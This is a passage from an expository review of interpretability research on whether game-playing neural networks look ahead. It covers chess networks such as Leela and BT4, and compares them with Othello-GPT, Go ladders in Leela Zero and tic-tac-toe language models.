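The knight puzzle suggests there are routes other than L12H12. Sandmann and colleagues estimated which move the network would prefer if it stopped computing after each layer. The knight move has a probability of 16% after layer 10, 35% after layer 11, 53% after layer 12 and 71% at the end. The rise at layer 12 is consistent with a contribution from L12H12, but the knight move is already the top choice after layer 9, and its probability more than doubles in layer 11, before L12H12 runs.

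L12H12 also behaves differently when the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight has less effect than zeroing all the others, the reverse of the main result. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different, less important function in these puzzles.

When the sacrificed knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, information that arrives at g6 could concern either move. To separate the two, the team took the puzzles where the first and second moves have different target squares and blocked the flow from the third move's target to the second move's target. This had an even smaller effect than blocking the flow to the first move's target, so they concluded that the first move's square is probably the one that matters. But the head does little in these puzzles anyway, so the test is weak evidence about what it does in sacrifices.

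### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

If Leela looks ahead to the rook arriving on h4, it must also compute what a rook could do from there. Jenner and colleagues looked for components that could help with this and found attention heads whose weights closely match the legal moves of one kind of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's move away. By inspecting the weights in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces, and suspect the network handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

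These piece-movement heads have uses in the current position, such as working out which pieces attack which squares. The team hypothesized that the network also uses them to process future moves. To test this, they blocked all information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. For example, if a rook moved to h4 on the third move, they blocked information leaving h4 in the rook heads.

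They left one connection in place, from the target square of the third move back to its source square. In the knight puzzle, this is the connection from h4 to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent that the rook can go to h4, but it should be less able to compute what the rook would do from there.

The knight puzzle illustrates the design but wasn't part of the experiment, because its line ends with the third move. The experiment used only puzzles with longer lines, where the third move has further consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5.

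This intervention is much larger than changing one weight in L12H12. It affects dozens of heads for a knight, bishop or rook, along with their many connections, so the 60% and 10% figures are not directly comparable.

The controls are more informative because they show that the damage depends on both the square of the third move and how the piece that goes there moves. Blocking the heads for the other kinds of piece at the same square had little effect, as did blocking information from a random square. If the heads carried only general facts about h4, such as which piece stands there, the bishop and knight heads should have mattered too.

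This is probably the team's most specific intervention, because it concerns the consequences of one future move. A learned pattern that includes the lines a rook would control from h4 could still explain the result. Jenner and colleagues also say that the piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler purposes, and that other heads, not tied to any one piece, are probably involved in look-ahead.

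### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network's activations identify the third move. To test that, the team trained a probe to find the move. They modeled it on L12H12, whose weights often link the first move's target to the third's. An attention head computes a score for a pair of squares from the activations on both, and the probe does the same:

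Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, y is any of the 64 squares, and h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a given layer. The matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. U and V each reduce a list of 768 numbers to 32. The probe scores y by multiplying the two shorter lists entry by entry and adding the products. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in the activations on each of the two squares when those on the other are held fixed.

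In the knight puzzle, the probe receives g6 as the target of the first move and should give its highest score to h4. A second probe of the same form then looks for the square the piece comes from:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_t₃ + c′ )

The second probe has its own matrices and predicts s₃, the source square of the third move. For example, given the target square h4, it should output d4. It receives the true target square in training, but in testing it must use the first probe's prediction.

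The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the third move's target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches 15% on a randomly initialized network, while guessing among 64 squares would give 2% or less, so the board and the architecture alone give the probe some help.

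The probe has a simple form, but U and V together contain 49,152 numbers, more than the number of puzzles in the training set. Memorizing those puzzles can't explain the result, because the team measured accuracy on puzzles the probe had not seen.

The choice of puzzles makes the probe's task much easier. Leela solves all of them, each has a single best line, and the opponent's reply is predictable. The probe also receives the target square of the first move, which the researchers can take from Leela's output. They point out that selecting puzzles this way makes such high accuracy possible in principle. The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Leela represents its second move in ordinary positions.

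The probing and intervention experiments are separate. Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret, and that the interventions are more robust but less obviously about look-ahead. When the team removed the probe's direction from the activations, Leela often played worse, but other changes to the activations did about as much damage. The team also had no results in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move.

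The experiments show that the third move can be read from the network's activations and that the activations on its target square affect the choice of the first move. However, each square holds 768 numbers, which encode many things about the position, and patching replaces all of them at once, so the effect may not come from the part that encodes the third move.

The main findings hold up under some variation. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions using Leela's estimate of its winning chances instead of the probability of the correct move and got similar results, as expected, since the two outputs share most of the network. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the square patching, the L12H12 ablation and the probing on 23,601 solved puzzles, using the original network with its game history. Their probe reached 90%.

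### An unknown algorithm

Jenner and colleagues do not describe the algorithm that produces these effects. Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but settled for the broader claim that the network looks ahead.

At least two procedures would fit that claim. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate on h4, and look for a first move that makes it possible, or it might start from several possible first moves and judge each by its best follow-up. Both procedures would require information about the rook's move to be passed to the g6 square, and both could use the rook heads to work out what the rook does on h4. The experiments follow only the correct line, so they cannot distinguish the two procedures. The paper also leaves open whether Leela compares different lines and how far ahead it looks.

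Leela's network has a component called smolgen that makes the algorithm harder to recover. In an ordinary transformer, the weight between two squares depends on the activations on those squares. Smolgen takes in the whole board and adjusts the weights in every head, so explaining why L12H12 links g6 to h4 in the knight puzzle would also require explaining what smolgen contributes. The team did not study smolgen's contribution, although they found that the ordinary part of the head's calculation was enough to read off the third move's target square.

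Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in the preprint, but used the slightly more cautious "clear evidence" in the published paper. In the post, Jenner expresses surprise at how little the team had to know about Leela's inner workings to get fairly good evidence that it looks ahead. Before the project, Jenner had assumed that finding such evidence and understanding the network would go together.

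## How far ahead the chess network looks and whether it compares lines

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. At that rate, there are nearly 43,000 (35³) possible lines of three moves, counting both players' moves, about 53 million of five and 64 billion of seven. Leela's network has 15 layers, so it cannot go through these lines one after another. If it searches at all, it must skip nearly all of them or work on many at the same time.

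The network could skip most lines, as Leela's external search does. In the self-play games that Monroe and colleagues used to train a newer Leela network, that search examined about 600 positions before each move. The network can also share work between lines, because it updates all 64 squares at once. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, it would need to work out only once what a rook on h4 attacks, however many lines put a rook there. There are too many lines for the network to search exhaustively, but it could still search selectively.

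In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz studied how far ahead Leela looks and whether it follows more than one line. Cruz used the same network as Jenner and colleagues and extended their methods.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Jenner and colleagues found much stronger effects when the opponent captures the piece that just moved, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The first move's target square is number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures on one square and then on another, and the fifth move lands on a third.

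The player makes the odd-numbered moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth and comes six moves after the one the network has to choose. To study it, Cruz collected 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. Such puzzles are rare, so Cruz used a looser filter than before. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and Leela had to give at least 50% only to the first three moves. In some of these puzzles, Leela might not find the fifth or seventh move even when it reached that position, which would make those moves harder to read from its activations at the start.

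The probes are less accurate for later moves. In 1123456 puzzles, the probe for the seventh move does only slightly better on Leela than on a randomly initialized network. Patching the seventh move's target square has a small effect in most groups of puzzles. Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence is much stronger for the fifth move than for the seventh.

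This decline could come from a calculation that becomes less reliable with each step, or from learned patterns, since any particular seven-move combination is rarer in training than a three-move one. In 12345 puzzles, however, the probe has more trouble with the fourth move, which is the opponent's, than with the fifth. This fits poorly with a network that plays out a line step by step, because it would have to settle on the fourth move before it could choose the fifth. But Leela may store the opponent's moves in a form that the probe misses, or the fifth move may be good against several replies.

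Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a weaker one in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the player captures a piece that has just moved. The effects for the third move follow the same order, with the largest in 112 puzzles, then 123, then 122. Cruz suggests that the network handles moves at different distances in similar ways. The order holds only partly for the seventh move. Cruz also proposed this pattern after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

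Which attention heads matter also depends on the type of puzzle. L12H12, which often links the third move to the first, also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's in 11223 and 11234 puzzles. But in 111 puzzles two heads in layer 11 have larger effects, and in 122 and 123 puzzles no head stands out. In some five-move groups, such as 11222 and 12223, the network depends mainly on another head in layer 12, L12H17. L12H12 has more effect when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 has more when it doesn't.

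Leela uses L12H12 at several distances, which suggests a mechanism more general than a rule for one combination. But Leela's dependence on captures and checkmates suggests something more specialized than search, because a search program would run the same procedure whether or not a line ended in mate. Leela may have several specialized mechanisms that each work at more than one distance.

Playing strength also declines with depth. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, without external search on forced mates. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network's top move kept the forced mate at every turn, so longer mates give it more chances to fail even if every move is equally difficult. Dividing each success rate by the rate for a mate one move shorter roughly corrects for this, because a correct first move in a mate in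 five leaves a mate in four.

| Forced mate in | Whole puzzle solved | Rough accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

A mate in five is nine moves long, counting both sides. BT4 finds the first move about three-quarters of the time, but Cruz found hardly any trace of the seventh move in the smaller network. Unless BT4 looks much further ahead than that network, it must often start such a mate correctly without representing how it ends. This is plausible because many mating attacks begin with a check or capture that looks strong even without seeing the mate.

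### Positions with two good first moves

To find out whether Leela compares lines, Cruz needed positions where it gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, A and B. After either move, Leela had to give at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single third move. One of the two lines had to be the principal variation, which had to be exactly three moves long and not end in mate, because the network seemed to behave differently when mate was likely.

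The target squares of the two first moves and the two third moves also had to be different, so that an experimenter could patch each one separately. The puzzles still had to be hard for the weak network. Out of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

Cruz then altered each position to make both first moves much less attractive but still legal, and patched single squares from the altered position into the original. Patching the target square of first move B consistently raised the odds of first move A, and vice versa. Patching the target square of the third move in line B also often raised the odds of A, and vice versa. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single good line. Cruz plots the results for four groups of puzzles, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles respectively, and the effects are clearest in the groups where L12H12 matters most.

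The first result follows almost directly from how the network scores moves. It scores B from B's source and target squares, so damaging the target square usually lowers B's score and raises the probability of the other moves. The result for the third moves is more informative because the network does not use a third move's square directly to score either first move. Information from that square must have reached one of the first moves through the intervening layers.

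The patch may have directly affected only B. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves together have 10%. If a patch halves B's weight before the network scales the probabilities to add up to one, A rises to 58%. Its log odds increase by 0.53, although A's own score has not changed. To separate the two cases, an experimenter could compare A with only the moves other than B. If A's probability also rose relative to those moves, the failure of line B would have raised A's score relative to theirs before the final scaling. Cruz reports only the log odds of each move against all the others.

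The attention results suggest that the two lines stay largely separate. The attention head L12H12 carries information from each line's third-move square to its first-move square, but little between the lines. But in a few positions that Cruz built by hand, where two different first moves each force mate, the head linked squares across the lines. None of the Lichess puzzles seemed to contain such a position, and Leela sometimes chose neither mate, so these examples are weak evidence about normal play.

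In some puzzles where the principal variation ended in mate but Leela chose a different first move, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the mating line. Leela therefore seems to represent some lines that it does not choose. However, attention weights alone do not show how it evaluates these lines, and a detector for familiar mating patterns would highlight the same squares.

### Separate pathways for different moves

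*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Rui Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the computation behind each candidate move in the chess network BT4. Each layer of BT4 has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each square separately. Individual MLP neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so Lin and colleagues trained simpler replacements that reproduce each MLP's output using features, most of which are inactive at any given time.

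The replacement for an MLP, called a transcoder, works in two steps:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP at one square. The first step computes 16,384 feature values, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step sums those 30 features' contributions to get ŷ, an approximation of the MLP's output. The replacement for attention also has 16,384 features per layer, with 30 active at each square. Each of these attention features moves one kind of information between squares. For example, a feature might become active on squares that the opponent's rook defends.

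To find the features behind a move, the researchers remove one feature's contribution at a time from the original network and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, then test how removing each one changes later features. They call the resulting network of influences a reasoning pathway. The replacements have errors of up to 30% of the size of the true output, and those for attention are least accurate in the middle layers, where Jenner and colleagues found the strongest effects of future moves.

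In the main case study, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, which is protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. Three attention features carry the information that the bishop covers h7, and blocking this information from d3 lowers the probability of the mating move to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied it onto h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

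They also found that removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defense. With the pawn in place, they argue, the network treats White's queen and king as safe and favors a cautious move. They only partly tested this explanation. When they edited the later features it depends on, the move probabilities changed by less than four percentage points, far less than the rise from removing the pawn feature.

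These edits show how the network combines attack and defense, but the mate takes only one move, so the case involves no future moves by White. The broader claim that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel rests on three measures of the pathways for its two most probable moves.

*Path overlap* is the number of features that two pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the 100 most influential features for each move, the average overlap is 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. For randomly chosen features it would be 0.17%. The overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square, which would be expected if the pathways reuse information about the piece there.

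*Path cohesion* is the average relative change in a later feature when the researchers remove an earlier one from the same pathway. *Path coupling* is the same average when the two features come from different pathways. In positions where the top move leads the second by at least 80 percentage points, cohesion is 67.1%, coupling is 1.8%, and overlap is also very low, at 1.63%.

Lin and colleagues use "parallel reasoning" to mean that the network works out different moves at the same time, using largely separate sets of features. The figures for positions where the network strongly favors one move are less reliable than they look. If the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second can have a probability of at most 10%. The researchers mainly study moves above 25% because noise affects them less, so some of the apparent separation may come from measuring the second move's pathway poorly.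 But overlap is also fairly low, at 8.39%, when the two moves are within 20 percentage points of each other.

The policy output itself encourages this separation. For each square, the network computes one list of numbers for a piece leaving it and another for a piece landing on it. The score for a move from s to t is the product of the two lists:

score(s → t) = q_s · k_t / √d

Here q_s is the list for the source square, k_t is the list for the target square, and d is the length of each list. One matrix multiplication gives scores for all 4,096 pairs of squares, and the network discards the illegal moves. It therefore has to bring the information about each move to that move's two squares by the final layer. In 1,000 random positions, Lin and colleagues found that almost all of the measured influence on the top move came from its source and target squares by the last layer. A network with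 no look-ahead would have to do the same, so separate pathways are weak evidence that this network follows separate lines.

### Evaluation and selection

Two learned patterns, one for each line, could produce the main results of both studies. Damaging B's third-move square would stop B's pattern from matching, so the network would switch to A without having worked out where either line leads. The patterns would also use mostly different features and have little effect on each other. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

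A split in probability between two moves also doesn't show whether the network compares lines. As Miłosz and colleagues point out, Leela learned to imitate visit counts that are themselves spread over several promising moves. In one endgame, BT4 gives White a near-certain chance of winning, but it assigns 68.7% to the only immediate mate and 26.6% to a check that does not mate. It can divide its probability like this without weighing the moves against each other at that moment.

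Selection is the easier half of search to find, because the engine plays the move with the highest score. Evidence is still missing that the network computes a value for the end of each line. Suppose it prefers line A to line B. If it chooses by comparing such values, it should switch to B when an experimenter raises B's value above A's, as if B won a rook instead of a pawn, and leaves B's moves intact.

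Neither study provides this evidence. Cruz's patches make a line worse by damaging the squares it uses, but they do not identify a value for the line. Lin and colleagues found features that track winning chances, including one in the last layer that is active on squares across the board when the network's predicted chance of winning is very high. These features describe the current position as a whole, and the study does not connect them to the positions at the ends of separate lines.

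The network still plays better when a separate procedure compares its possible moves. Monroe and colleagues ran the network on the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best value estimate. This solved 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 93.5% for the policy's top move, and raised the rating from 2374 to 2466, but used about 20 times as much computation. A single forward pass therefore misses some good moves that the same network can identify by evaluating the resulting positions, which limits how complete any internal comparison can be.

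Jenner described a more direct test of evaluation to Filan. In a few puzzles, two different first moves could start a mating sequence. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team intervened on one of these moves, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. A search that valued a position by its best available line would behave this way.

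Two patterns that each add to the log odds of winning could produce the same result, because a winning estimate cannot go above 100%. Suppose the log odds are zero without either pattern, and each pattern adds 5. The estimate is 99.995% with both patterns, 99.3% with one, and 50% with neither. Losing the first pattern would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point and losing the second would lower it by about 49, although each loss lowers the log odds by 5. In a network that takes the better of two equally good lines, losing one line would leave the log odds unchanged. Jenner's team never ran the test on a larger scale, partly because they had no easy way to find enough suitable puzzles automatically.

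## Whether the chess results show look-ahead or recognition of patterns

A pair of learned patterns can imitate a comparison between two mating lines, and learned patterns may explain many of the other results on Leela too. The commenter who raised this objection to Jenner and colleagues writes on the online forum LessWrong under the name p.b., and later tested it on Leela itself. The argument runs as follows:

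1. To judge whether a combination works, a network needs information about the squares that later moves will use. This holds whether it calculates the combination or recognizes it as a multi-move pattern.
2. Leela finds the right move in the puzzles, so it must have this information, and damaging the information will make it miss the move.
3. The interventions therefore show that Leela has the information and uses it, but not how Leela arrived at it.
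4. An algorithm would also work in unusual positions, while a pattern works only in positions like those in training.
5. An algorithm that found a forced win would make the network confident of winning. A network that chose the first move because it looked right might still expect to lose.

The objection that interventions cannot distinguish calculation from recognition is convincing for patches on single squares. It is less convincing for the attention heads, because Leela could succeed without one head out of 360 carrying such information in many different combinations. But as p.b. replied to Jenner, a network that recognizes patterns can also share general circuits, so the attention-head evidence weakens the objection without refuting it.

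The claim about unusual positions rests on how quickly the number of possible combinations grows. Nearly every long combination is new, so no network can have learned it as a pattern, but a player who calculates can still find it if each reply is forced. In p.b.'s account, human players both recognize patterns and calculate. For example, p.b. would recognize the knight sacrifice on g6 and play it instantly in a blitz game after checking that its conditions hold. Calculation takes effort, goes through positions one at a time, and finds possibilities that experience with similar positions would not have suggested.

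The claim about confidence depends on how Leela learned to estimate its winning chances. According to Sandmann and colleagues, it learned from the results of games in which a tree search chose every move. In those games, a player with a short forced mate would nearly always have found it and won. A network that detected such a mate should therefore have learned to estimate its winning chances at close to 100%.

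### A test on composed problems

To test the last two claims, p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent these problems instead of taking them from games. The positions often look strange, and the first move is usually meant to be hard to guess. If Leela relies on patterns from ordinary games, it should have trouble with these problems.

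p.b. removed problems with invented rules, checked the rest with the engine Stockfish, and was left with 54,424 in which White moves and wins. In many of them, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the hard part is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 are forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

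Leela's first choice was the winning move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. Uniform guessing among the legal moves would succeed only a few percent of the time, so Leela knows a great deal that carries over to strange positions. The other results were less favorable to look-ahead:

| Measure | What calculation would predict | What p.b. found |
|---|---|---|
| Success by length of the mate | Longer mates are harder | Leela solved longer mates more often |
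| Winning estimate in solved mates | High, perhaps falling with length | About 40% at every length |
| Winning estimate in unsolved mates | Clearly lower than in solved ones | About 30% |
| Winning estimate in solved problems where White is far behind in material | High, because the win outweighs the material | Close to zero |

The result about length is weak evidence. p.b.'s own explanation is that shorter problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make attractive. Length would then be related to difficulty for a reason unrelated to Leela, and a network that looked a few moves ahead could show the same trend. When Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer network BT4 on forced mates, its success fell steadily with length.

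Leela's estimates of its winning chances are harder to explain away. The 40% average for the mates it solved could include a minority in which it did find the win. If it gave 95% in those and 30%, the average for unsolved mates, when it only guessed the first move, it would have found the win in about 15% of the mates it solved. That figure is only illustrative, because solved and unsolved problems also differ in material and other ways, but it shows that the averages leave little room for frequent calculation. According to p.b., the full distributions of estimates for the two groups also look similar, with no sign of a jump in confidence when Leela picks the winning move.

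The effect of material also suggests recognition of patterns. A person who sees a forced mate knows that being a queen down no longer matters. Leela chose the only winning move in these positions but still rated White as lost. A side so far behind in material would usually have lost in Leela's training games, so a learned rule about material would produce this estimate.

### Jenner's reply and what each side concedes

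Jenner thinks the problems are too hard. In many of them, Leela probably does not detect the win and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural. The low estimates would then show how Leela behaves when it guesses, but not how it behaves when it finds a tactic. The original study's filter was meant to exclude such cases. If a much weaker network fails to find the first move, Leela's success is better evidence that it noticed something not obvious.

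This reply fits p.b.'s figures. But if natural-looking moves solve half of a collection that composers designed to be hard to guess, a correct first move is weak evidence of look-ahead elsewhere too, and much depends on how well the weak network screens out puzzles that can be solved by guessing. That network is much smaller than Leela, so Leela can know patterns that solve a puzzle the weak network fails. p.b. had considered a similar filter and expected critics to object that it selected problems because transformers are bad at them.

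Jenner and p.b. disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner finds it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. In p.b.'s view, the results are also consistent with a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner and p.b. still disagree about how much the test rules out. While p.b. accepts that clear proof that Leela does not calculate would require control over the training data or much better tools for interpreting networks, p.b. thinks the test rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's success. Jenner objects that one narrow set of very hard problems cannot support that conclusion.

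They also disagree about whether there is a boundary between pattern recognition and search. According to p.b., a network that recognizes patterns improves by storing more of them, while a search needs less stored knowledge. A network moving from one to the other should therefore at some point start to replace stored knowledge with an algorithm. This happens in grokking, where a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later switches to a general rule, but p.b. thinks it does not happen in Leela.

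Jenner would also place Leela short of such a turning point, but doubts that one exists. Jenner imagines a range from a table that lists a move for every position to a tree search with no heuristics. A network stores less as soon as it moves away from the table. Jenner could not think of an experiment for which p.b.'s prediction would clearly differ from Jenner's. But p.b.'s objection requires only one kind of network that plainly recognizes patterns and would still produce the paper's results, not a sharp boundary.

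### Changing the game

Composed problems use the ordinary rules and ordinary-looking sets of pieces. Other researchers have tested chess transformers further from their training by changing the starting position. In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces on each player's back rank start in a shuffled order. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer with 9 million parameters had a blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1539 would be expected to score about 5% against a player rated 2054.

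*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports more mixed results for a transformer trained to copy moves from games. In positions very different from any it had seen, the transformer reliably played legal moves and often sensible ones. Its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960 and to Horde, a variant in which one side has a mass of pawns instead of the usual pieces. Against players on Lichess, though, it was nearly as strong in Chess960 as in standard chess.

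Neither study tested Leela, and a loss of strength in Chess960 doesn't distinguish well between look-ahead and pattern recognition. Openings are mostly a matter of judgment, and a network that looked ahead would also judge unfamiliar openings badly. The contrast between rules and strategy is more useful evidence. These networks apply the rules for moving a bishop even in unfamiliar positions, but how well they use the bishop depends more on whether the position is familiar. A pattern-recognizing network built on general circuits, as p.b. describes, would show the same difference.

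### A stock of rules for Othello

Researchers have documented heuristics in more detail in other games. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal Othello moves by training on sequences of random legal moves. In Othello, a player may place a piece on an empty square if a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces runs from that square to one of the player's own. The opponent's pieces in that line then change color.

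Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square is empty, the player's or the opponent's, and that editing the activations changes which moves the network predicts are legal. Jenner and colleagues have the same two kinds of evidence for future moves in Leela. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examines how the network computes the board state and derives the legal moves from it.

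For the second step, the researchers listed all 1,036 arrangements of a line that can make a move legal. They treated each neuron as on above some threshold and compared it with these arrangements on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons that matched a group of arrangements almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. In just three of the layers, neurons that each support a single move covered 75% of all the arrangements at that standard.

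Removing one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the other moves. So each detector contributes a little, and others overlap with it. In the last layer, removing a detector raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. The researchers think these late neurons suppress moves that already have too much support, since the network trained on random play and should give all legal moves equal probability.

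The network seems to determine the color of the pieces with rules that are often right but sometimes wrong. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, even when B4 or C4 actually isn't. Later layers usually correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess is that the network consists of many independent rules of this kind, but they call their report interim and do not rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

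A commenter on the report argued that a fast parallel algorithm would look much like a set of heuristics. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of small logical checks, none of which looks like addition. The checks form an algorithm because a short description generates all of them. By that standard, the 1,036 detectors are not obviously heuristics, because one sentence of the rules generates the full list. The faulty rule about A4 is better evidence of heuristics, as is the network's 0.01% error rate, since a simple program for the rules of Othello would never pick an illegal move.

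The Othello results show that a network can use local rules to compute a representation of a board it never receives as input, and then use that representation. Leela could represent the rook's future move in the same way. But Othello-GPT only has to list legal moves, which does not require considering future positions, and a network can store a detector for each of 1,036 arrangements. A network could not store one for every chess combination, so Leela's patterns would have to be much more general.

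Another commenter pointed out that working out the Othello board directly, by replaying the game one move at a time, can take 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers. Rules of thumb may be close to the best it can do. Long step-by-step calculations are difficult for Leela for a similar reason, though the puzzles in question would require only a few steps.

### Reading ladders in Go

A ladder in Go is closer to the chess puzzles because human players read it by looking ahead. One player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move, so the defender has to respond each time. The attacker captures the group at the edge of the board, unless one of the defender's stones is already in the path and lets the group escape. A player who starts a ladder without checking for such a "ladder breaker" can lose badly many moves later.

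Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero is a Go network, separate from the chess network but with the same kind of training. Many other Go programs use extra code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero's network receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is.

Du built 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a ladder breaker. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. Du then copied activations from the network's run on the board with the breaker into its run on the board without it, and measured how much of this difference the copy reproduced. Copying channel 118 alone, one of 256, in the first five of 40 layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%.

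The judgment forms early in the network. Information can travel at most two points per layer, and channel 118 registers the breaker about as soon as information about it could arrive, which leaves few layers for playing out the moves along the way. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder on the board, the policy's output changed completely but channel 118 stayed nearly the same, so the channel does not record the outcome of a chase. It more likely records that a stone stands somewhere along a diagonal path, and later layers combine this with signs that a ladder has begun.

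A shortcut like this lets a network predict how a long sequence of moves will end without representing the sequence. It is also less general than reading the ladder would be. Leela Zero was much worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than the two lengths Du settled on, and Du suspects that long ladders were too rare in training, since good players seldom play them out. The network has separate mechanisms for each of the four directions a ladder can run, although it performs about equally well in all of them.

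If Leela's activations on h4 resembled channel 118, they would encode something like "a rook can reach this square and check the king along an open file", whether or not a knight could sacrifice itself on g6. Patching them would still make Leela miss the sacrifice, so the large effects in the chess study are compatible with this explanation. The comparison is limited because a ladder in Go follows such a regular path that scanning a diagonal is nearly always enough to predict its outcome, and few chess combinations have a shortcut this simple.

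Another known weakness of Go networks also looks like a failure of heuristics. A Go player commenting on Du's post described positions in which Leela Zero misjudges whether a large group is one move from capture. The player concluded that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work. Researchers have exploited a related error in the stronger program KataGo by building a large ring-shaped group that the network wrongly considers safe.

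### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a full search can find the best move in each. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, used such a search to train three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on the game, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the best move. The models received the board as text and wrote out some reasoning before their move.

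The strongest model chose a best move in 77% of positions it had not trained on and 79% of those it had, so it had not simply memorized answers. It also drew all 16 of its games against a small commercial model. Nagar and Tan then looked for concepts that a strategic player would use. Probes could perfectly identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, but they could already do so before training. They were much worse at identifying whether the player had a guaranteed win or had to block a threat. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, even though training had greatly improved the model's play.

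Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the game, so a player who worked out the consequences of each move would choose the matching move on both boards. The researchers tested the model on pairs of boards with a single best move each, and its choices matched in about 60% of pairs. If it answered each board independently with 78% accuracy, it would get both right in 61% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the 78% figure also covers easier positions, but the model shows little sign of treating the two boards as the same problem.

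Patching located the choice of move near the end of the network. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves, and copied activations from one board to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. Patching layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. Patching layer 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

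Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of the information in the prompt, without developing strategic concepts. That is plausible for the activations they measured, but they measured them at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. Their probes would therefore not detect look-ahead that happens in the text the models write. The probes also cover only the concepts that the researchers defined.

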